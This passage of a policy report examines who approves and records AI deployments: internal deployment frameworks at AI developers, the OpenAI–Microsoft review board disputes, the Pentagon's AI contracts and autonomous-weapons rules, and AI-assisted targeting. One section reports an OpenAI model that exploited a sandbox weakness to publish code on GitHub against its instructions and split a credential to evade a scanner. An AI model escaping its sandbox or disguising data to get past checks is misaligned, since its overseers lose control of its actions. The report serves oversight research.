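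Anthropic would not say whether anyone had used Claude in the raid, and may have had no independent way to find out. In a court statement in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, said that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude, and could not switch the model off or change it during an operation. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the claims are plausible for a model running on a classified network that the supplier's staff cannot enter.

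Anthropic could know which model it had supplied and on what terms, and Palantir could know how its product used the model. Only the armed forces were sure to know the purpose of an operation and who had ordered it. Anthropic's usage policy for its customers therefore worked only if military users, who reached the model through Palantir, knew the policy and chose to follow it.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

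In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within six months, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints", according to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up, because agencies can buy data about Americans without a warrant and AI can assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) makes a similar point, calling lawfulness a minimum standard that will look less reliable as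 AI improves. It adds that a company's red lines do little unless enforceable contracts and technical safeguards support them.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that the law already limits what the armed forces may do. They argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Their case is strong on democratic authority, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Depending on a single supplier is also a practical worry. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that this worry, more than the lawsuits, explains the contract rules in NSPM-11, the June 2026 order on national security AI.

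The Pentagon's argument settles who should decide, but it leaves open whether anyone records the decision. Under a narrow contract, a military user who wanted to go beyond the limits would have to ask the supplier for an exception, and the request would leave a record at both organisations. A contract that permits "any lawful use" approves all lawful uses in advance, so users have no need to ask. A government lawyer may still write an opinion on whether a use is lawful, but the government can classify it and keep the only copy.

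In late February 2026 the administration began moving to other suppliers, cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic brought two lawsuits. On 26 March Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco hearing one of them, temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington hearing the other refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

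Both cases were still open when President Trump signed NSPM-11. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the order came too late to affect them. He thought that if the government lost, it could use the order to try again to cancel the contracts. Tillipman considered that a long shot. The National Security Agency was reportedly still using another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, under the order's waiver provision. Tillipman expects the government to seek contract terms that make it easier to remove subcontractors as well as main suppliers. To enforce such terms, agencies would need to know which models are in the products they buy, and that knowledge would at least improve their records of what they have acquired.

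### Zero data retention and the only copy

Under a zero data retention term, the AI provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's outputs. Providers otherwise tend to store them for a limited period, partly to look for misuse. Forethought says that government contracts often require zero retention, though it gives no figure, and cites this as a reason companies are badly placed to police government use. On a classified network, the provider may have no copy even without such a term, if it cannot access the data.

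The security case for zero retention is good. A collection of military prompts could reveal targets, informants and plans, and each extra copy adds to the risk of theft by spies or leaks by careless employees. Clearview's security failure shows that a police supplier may not protect even its customer list.

But that failure also revealed how widely police were using the software, and the Canadian regulator could compare the RCMP's figure with one from the company's records. If Clearview had kept no records, the regulator would have had only the RCMP's count of 78 uses, which relied partly on officers' memories. The company's records were valuable because the police could not edit them and had forgotten, or never known, what they contained.

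In the Australian case, the AFP asked Clearview in May 2020 to confirm that it had deleted the force's accounts, and in June the company confirmed that it had removed them and all the associated user data. This was a sensible way to protect images from child-abuse investigations. But the OAIC later found that the AFP had no logs showing who had used the tool, and that for many searches it had no record of which image the officer had uploaded. The deletion therefore probably destroyed the best evidence of what officers had done.

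Forethought proposes that governments log their AI use comprehensively and that US law treat these logs as federal records. Deleting them without authorisation would then breach records law, but an agency under investigation would still hold the only copy.

An inspector general with the right clearance, instead of the AI company, could hold a second copy on a separate classified system that the company's uncleared employees could not read. This would meet most of the security objection, although an enemy who broke into that system would find a great deal of information in one place. The copy should also include the approval for each use. The regulator learned from Clearview's records that the RCMP had made 521 searches, but could not learn from them why officers had made the searches or who had allowed them.

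## Who approves sensitive deployments inside AI companies

Canada's privacy regulator could check the police's count of face searches because the supplier had kept its own count. When an AI company uses its own model internally, it is the supplier, the customer and the approver, so there is no second set of records to compare. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines this internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it.

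Using a model internally can be riskier than releasing the same model to the public. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which are designed to comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. The model may be able to change the company's code, call on other AI systems and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do.

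### From trained model to agent access

An internal deployment involves at least four decisions: whether to let a small team use a newly trained model, whether to open it later to other staff, whether to give it the passwords and permissions it needs to work as an agent, and whether to retrain it or connect it to new tools while people are using it. The safety frameworks that the leading developers publish deal mainly with how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, so they are clearest about the first two decisions.

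OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports this committee receives, its decision and its reasoning. A committee of the board of directors can demand information, and the board can reverse the final decision. The framework does not cover every internal tool. It covers an agent that only staff will use if the agent is significant and substantially more capable than earlier systems, and OpenAI itself judges whether the agent meets those conditions.

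Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy gave decisions about a model's danger level and deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They worked from a written report on the model's capabilities and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. An investigator who knew the date of a decision could work out who held both posts. The new policy centres on risk reports and safety roadmaps, and a risk report need not record who gave access to which staff.

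The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns approval to corporate governance bodies, such as internal safety councils, and not to a named post. If a model could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also reviews safety cases (written arguments that the risks are acceptably low) for large-scale internal deployments. The company decides what counts as large-scale, and therefore which internal deployments get this review.

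None of the three frameworks requires a named person to approve each set of permissions an agent receives. In practice, a team leader or system administrator probably grants them under ordinary security rules, and the earlier decision about the model serves as a blanket approval. This is a weakness because a model that can only read documents poses a very different risk from the same model when it can launch training runs. An approval could also be out of date within days if the system changes. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems may change faster than public ones, because no customers depend on a stable version and there are no release dates to work towards.

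Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, but they never release some models. An outsider can learn from the frameworks which office should decide on a deployment, but not whether that office made the decision, when it did so, or who it delegated the decision to.

### The Bing test in India

The best-documented disputes about approval concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its investor and partner. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff prepared detailed papers recording how they had assessed and managed the risks. Microsoft added that several models, including GPT-4, had been through the process.

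That statement is compatible with an earlier test that skipped the review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. She was a witness in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not consider the model itself a huge risk but worried about the precedent, because companies will need safety processes that people reliably follow as the technology becomes more powerful. The Bing test involved members of the public, so it was not an internal deployment, but it did show that a launch could go ahead before the internal approval body had evaluated the model.

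The test took place in 2022 without users' knowledge, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. The investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, also found that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance.

Some of the older evidence is weaker than it looks. Fortune (2023) reported that Gupta, a user in India, had met a hostile Bing chatbot months before its public launch. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney, as the chatbot was known, was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models". Gupta's exchange therefore shows that Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public, but not that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had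 not initially revealed the test in India. As a result, outsiders had to piece this together from user complaints.

It is also unclear what OpenAI's leaders knew. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman, the chief executive, failed to tell the board about the test, which implies he knew of it. Madhyamam's summary suggests Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, and that Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting. If both accounts are right, someone below OpenAI's leadership may have advised against the test, and Altman may have learned of it later. None of these accounts names the person at Microsoft who approved it.

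The board had trouble checking even the reviews that took place. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. If the directors had routinely received the committee's written decisions, they would not have had to rely on the chief executive's account.

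### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute was about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go to the DSB. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided it did not. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

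The jury watched Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. A Reuters report quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz states that she learned from Kwon that the claimed legal approval was untrue. This is stronger than her quoted words, which allow for a misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon, although she did say that Altman's statement to her was false. Peters does not name the model. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from McCauley's testimony, as reported by Sarkari Forms, and from questions put to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

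Sutskever had included the episode in a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. His sworn evidence of 1 October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, weakens the memo as a source. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand.

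Murati's testimony is therefore the main evidence, and the memo does little to corroborate it because the memo relies on her. Altman testified on 12 May, and *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his general defence of his honesty. Musk lost the case (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*), but his claims were about OpenAI's departure from its non-profit mission, so the result does not settle who was right about the review.

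A rule that only a signed waiver could exempt a model from review would have made the dispute much easier to resolve. Murati could have asked Altman for the waiver, and if there was none, she would have known that the model still needed review. Instead she had to compare two colleagues' accounts, and a court heard about it more than two years later. Her check worked, since the model did go through the DSB, but it depended on a senior executive being suspicious enough to contact the lawyer. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive might well have gone ahead.

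Review by the DSB was not necessarily rigorous either. In her deposition, Toner said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial. She compared building AI models to alchemy, because there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe.

### OpenAI's paused long-horizon model

A more recent case took place almost entirely inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that it had suspended and then restored its staff's access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use as limited and monitored.

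The model had twice worked around its restrictions. In one test, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit their code on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its code on GitHub. In another test, after a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed the credential.

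OpenAI then paused the deployment. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out first. OpenAI then restored limited access.

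The published account attributes each of these decisions to "we". It does not mention the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board, and it gives no date for the pause. A record may still exist. If OpenAI treated the model as a significant internal agent under its own framework, it should have a documented recommendation and the reasons for it. An outsider can't tell whether it does, or whether the person who accepted the remaining risk was also the one who wanted the model back in use.

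The account does identify one kind of approver, the user. When the monitor halts a session, the user receives an alert, examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is quick, and the user probably understands the task better than anyone else, but also wants it finished. For serious alerts, a second person could make the decision, and the log could record the reason along with the decision.

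The public learned of the pause on 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI had begun restoring access. Other entrants in the contest had seen part of the evidence much earlier in the GitHub submission, which OpenAI had not closed when they read it. Six later record-setting entries, including one by a model from Anthropic, cite the submission. The entrants could use the submitted code, but they could not tell from it that the model had escaped a sandbox to publish it.

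Within weeks, OpenAI imposed stricter controls, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and after an upcoming model, Astra, had shown signs of critical hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company restricted code execution and assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Assessing each workload is much closer to a specific authorisation than approving a model as a whole, if the assessors record their names and what they allowed.

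### The case for confidentiality and speed

OpenAI argues that the episode supports releasing models gradually. No fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a company has to let some people use it, watch closely and be ready to stop. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar argument about Sydney in 2023, telling a New York Times reporter that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". If every small trial had to wait for a committee's approval, staff would find fewer faults before release, or would run trials without telling it.

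There are also good reasons not to publish the details. A description of a model's safeguards can help people defeat them. Naming the staff who control access to a powerful model could expose them to bribery, harassment or foreign spies. Competitors would like to know which models a company is using to speed up its research, and when it began. Stix and colleagues expect the commercial pressure for secrecy to grow. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leading company can use its best model to extend its lead, and may prefer to keep that model to itself.

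These arguments justify keeping an approval record inside the company, but not leaving it unwritten. The argument from speed is strongest against long reviews by large committees. It is much weaker against a short entry that gives the approver, the model version, the permitted tools and an expiry date, which would take a few minutes to write. Gradual release depends on such entries, because a company that wants to pause a model needs to know who has access to it and on what terms. Scott's argument also applies better to employees than to the members of the public in the Indian test, who did not know they were taking part.

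### Apollo's proposed overseers

Stix and colleagues propose that each leading developer create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These bodies would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal deployment and to enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on internal use. Those rules would set out who may use a highly advanced system and under what conditions, with tiers of access based on need and possibly security clearance. Before deploying a system internally, the company would write a system card describing the system's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

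The system card is probably the most useful part for tracing approval, because it would give outsiders a dated document about a model unknown to the public. The two bodies would help if they controlled access in practice. The DSB had thresholds, procedures and detailed papers, but Microsoft still ran the test in India, and OpenAI's chief executive could reportedly tell a colleague that a model was exempt. A new board would be harder to bypass if the company's systems blocked staff and agents from accessing a model until the board had entered its approval. The company would also need to decide who could overrule the board, and require that person to sign.

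Apollo addresses its recommendations to companies, which can decline them. It suggests that governments could offer companies benefits such as access to energy or help with security in return for information about internal systems.

### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the frontier AI rules that the European Union and the United States adopted or proposed in 2025. The rules often do not make clear whether they cover internal use. They rely on assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which internal systems exist. This last gap is circular because regulators need information to know where to look, but can get that information only by looking.

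The three main sets of rules have different requirements, but none would let an outsider find out who had approved a particular internal deployment.

| Rules | Internal use | Responsibility and documents | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Apparently covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Assigned roles for managing risk; a safety framework; a detailed report when a model goes on the market | A report on each internal deployment and its approver |
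| California's SB 53 | Covered if "extensive", which the law does not define | A published framework; confidential summaries of internal-use risks, normally every quarter | The approver, and the test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered on the same undefined condition | Similar summaries; registration of developers | The approver, and a list of each developer's internal systems |

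The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes furthest in assigning responsibility. Signatories must assign oversight of serious risks to a senior body, such as a board committee, and make particular executives responsible for managing them. They must also keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after putting it on the market, but it is unclear when that period would start for a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. A model that writes a company's everyday software would be hard to fit into it.

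The Code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides which changes are material. If an engineer gives an existing model access to more systems, the model can do far more damage, but this may not count as a change in its capabilities under the Code.

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risks of internal use and describes their internal governance. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. But a developer can comply with these rules without recording who approved a deployment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires developers to register, so the state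 will know which companies to question.

Both states also require reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither can independently verify what companies report. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose developers submit trial plans before testing begins. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and models. But its penalties would apply only once a company released a system externally, and officials would first have to know whom to investigate.

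The quarterly summaries could close part of this gap without revealing how any model works. Each could list the models in extensive internal use, with the date of the latest approval, the approver's post and the most powerful permissions granted to agents. Under the current laws, a state could receive accurate summaries all year without learning who had allowed an agent to start a training run.

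## How the military records approval of AI systems and AI-assisted strikes

The US military's rules on approval are more specific than AI companies' published frameworks. They specify which officials, by position, must approve an autonomous weapon, and the law of war makes a commander responsible for each strike. In principle, an investigator can follow the chain of command (the line of officials through which authority passes down) to the person who approved the weapon or the strike. But the record may contain almost nothing beyond the approver's name, and some of the software that influences strikes does not count as a weapon.

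### Approving an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers at both stages. The third approver is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

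Before the military fields a weapon, these officials must verify that testers tried it in realistic conditions, that trained operators can switch it off and that lawyers have completed their review. The weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. This ties approval to a particular version of the system, unlike the UK's port procedures. But the directive does not prescribe a form for the decision or require the officials to give reasons.

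Many weapons are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships by shooting down incoming missiles and drones. The directive tells the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that purchasing rules require staff to document each exemption, but it does not name the official who decides that a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity on this point. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a service or agency asks. As with the "high-impact" label in the civilian inventory, a decision by someone less senior can determine whether senior officials have to sign anything.

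The definition of fielding leaves some room too. It covers any operational use, even of a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions or that those that did had received waivers. The Pentagon has since declined to clarify this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies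 the directive.

Congress now receives more information than the public. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The secretary need not name who asked for the waiver. The secretary must also report to the same committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Together, the notices and reports come fairly close to a classified register open to legislators, though only for one class of AI.

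### The update due in September 2026

NSPM-11, the White House order on national security AI, gave the secretary until 3 September 2026 to issue an updated directive and required annual reviews after that. No public announcement of a new version has come to light, and it is unconfirmed whether he issued one. The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) criticised the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Military Times still referred to the 2023 directive when it covered a congressional hearing on military AI in September. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so some legislators may know more.

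The contents of the update, if it exists, are also unknown. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon implied in its January order on "any lawful use" contracts that it would reassess its earlier restraints. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a change in the other direction: treating the AI software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

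CSIS's proposal matters for records because the 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb may therefore need no senior approval under the directive, even if it affects who dies more than the missile's guidance system does. The record of how the military used such a program has to come from the approval of each strike.

### From a proposed target to a strike

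The CNN reporter Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that commanders must take feasible steps to minimise civilian casualties whatever technology they use, and that military lawyers called judge advocates advise them. The Joint Staff's targeting manual sets out the procedure in more detail. Its latest public edition is from 2018.

For a target planned in advance, analysts build a file on the site and explain why striking it would serve the commander's aims. Other intelligence staff verify the evidence and check the site against a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. Planners and lawyers consider the law of war, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians. The commander or a delegate then approves a list of targets. For an urgent target, staff may do the same checks in minutes, and the record may be little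 more than a chat message or an entry in an operations log.

| Step | Record it normally leaves | What may be missing if staff used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A target file with the location, function, images and sources | Whether software proposed the target, which version it was and how confident it was |
| Intelligence check | The checker's office, the date and the result | How old the data was, and whether the checker looked beyond the software's summary |
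| Legal review | Written advice, or a note that a lawyer agreed | Which evidence the lawyer saw |
| Commander's approval | An approved list, or a log entry with the time | What the commander saw and for how long |

An auditor could find every record listed in the middle column and still be unable to tell whether anyone had questioned the software.

AI could also improve these records. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify possible targets and pass them through a series of steps for leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously done this by hand across eight or nine systems. A single system can store every recommendation and the time of every click more reliably than nine separate ones could. But the public does not know which of these details the Pentagon keeps, or for how long.

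Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, the department already requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Recording the same three items in a target file would fill much of the table's right-hand column.

### Named commanders and empty approvals

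Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 US bombing of Iran, said his command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. His successor used it in the 2026 war. The time spent reviewing each target cannot be calculated, because neither the number of approvers nor the time each spent is public. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have an average of less than 90 seconds for each, but in practice commanders delegate, and analysts may have studied some of the sites for years.

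Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time to stop it. Under Thompson's test of responsibility, a commander who approved a strike without time to examine it did cause the outcome, but can plead ignorance. Whether the plea succeeds depends on who set the pace and whether the commander could have slowed it down, neither of which can be established from the approval alone.

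Investigators may not be able to reconstruct an AI system's recommendation later. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs, and that it is harder to work out how more complex systems produced a recommendation. Rerunning the software months later, on updated data, might not reproduce what the commander saw, so staff need to save the output when they use it.

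The Pentagon's position, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, is that "humans make decisions". An official added that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. Like NSPM-11's rule that commanders are accountable, this position establishes who must answer for a strike but not whether the decision was sound. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. To answer that, investigators need to know what the output was.

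### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people were killed, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas, citing Iranian state media, reports that at least 168 children were killed. Bloomberg News gives an estimate of 120 children. The first two figures may be the same count, with one source describing all the dead as children.

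US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not released their findings by the September hearing, and no published account names the commander who approved the target or the staff who checked it.

The error most likely came from outdated information about the site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that by 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. Someone checking recent public sources could have discovered that the building was a school.

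It is less clear whether AI played a part. Sources told CNN that tools including Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders in the Iran war, but that does not show that any of them were used in the decision about this school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. In May, Lyngaas reported that AI's role was still unclear. In September, three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

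Outdated data could have caused the strike in at least three ways. An analyst could have copied an old entry from a database without using AI. Software could have proposed the building from the same entry, and a hurried checker could have accepted it. Or the software could have flagged a discrepancy that someone dismissed. The commander's approval might look identical in all three cases, but different people would be responsible and the remedy would differ. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have saved the children at Minab if someone had acted on the warning.

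### The aborted interdiction and the inspectors general

The senators' letter also cited a public report about US Special Operations Command Pacific. The command had allegedly distributed intelligence containing false AI-generated information, and the military aborted an interception operation. It is unclear from the letter whether the false information prompted the operation or only its cancellation. If staff cancelled the operation because they had noticed the error, a human check worked, though late. The senators were alarmed partly because such intelligence could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary.

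The missing approval in this case may be the earlier decision to release the intelligence report. Someone normally approves a report's release before a command distributes it, and every later reader assumes that this person checked the sources. A commander who acts on the report may not know that a language model wrote part of it. To trace the error, an investigator would need a record of who approved the release and which passages came from AI.

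Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees and its defence spending subcommittee, signed the letter. They asked Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine both incidents. They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. An inspector general could read a classified target file without waiting for the Pentagon to publish its findings, but could not recover a recommendation if nobody had saved it.

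The department has lost some of its capacity to study civilian harm. In May 2026 its inspector general found that staff working on civilian harm had left or been reassigned, that funding for a platform to manage data on such harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Military Times reports these findings in its account of the September hearing, where Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians.

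Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in each incident, which the law does not specifically require. This would be easy if target files already recorded AI use. If they did not, officials would have to ask people what they remembered using. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the Pentagon to check whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified their targets across thousands of strikes. This check would also include errors that killed nobody, and so show how much commanders should have trusted the software.

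### Lavender and blanket approval

The most detailed allegation that an army approved an AI system's targets wholesale concerns Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found the system about 90% accurate, and gave officers sweeping approval to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

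Abraham's sources also described general limits on civilian deaths. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in one on a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

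The two accounts conflict mainly over what happened between a name appearing in the system and a strike. Abraham's six sources were anonymous but had direct experience of the work. The military's denial is incomplete, because a database that combines intelligence sources can also score people, and officers in a rapid bombing campaign may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination. An investigator with access to the target files could test the denial by checking a few hundred at random for a dated analysis. If the files held only a name, a score and an approval 20 seconds later, Abraham's account would be hard to dispute.

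If the sources are right, the most important authorisation was the blanket approval that permitted all the later ones. Whoever gave it decided that an error rate of about 10% was acceptable. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Abraham does not name the person who made that decision. An investigator who looked only at individual strikes would find junior officers who followed the policy and could miss the person who set it.

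### The unpublished targeting doctrine

US doctrine now envisages machines starting some of these actions. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting manual in April 2026 but did not publish it, although it is not classified. Bloomberg News, which read the manual and revealed the changes in June, reports that a chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

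The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any such system. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the update came from a multi-year process, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

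If AI initiates an action and a person only monitors it, there may be no approval of the particular strike to record. The last decision a person certainly made was to activate the system against specified targets, in a specified area, for a specified time. The activation order then has to contain what a target file contains now, plus the name of the person monitoring and the conditions for stopping. Without a short time limit like the three days at UK ports, the order would become a blanket approval for whatever the system attacked. Under the 2023 directive, autonomous weapons are already expected to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, so a commander would have to set these limits anyway.

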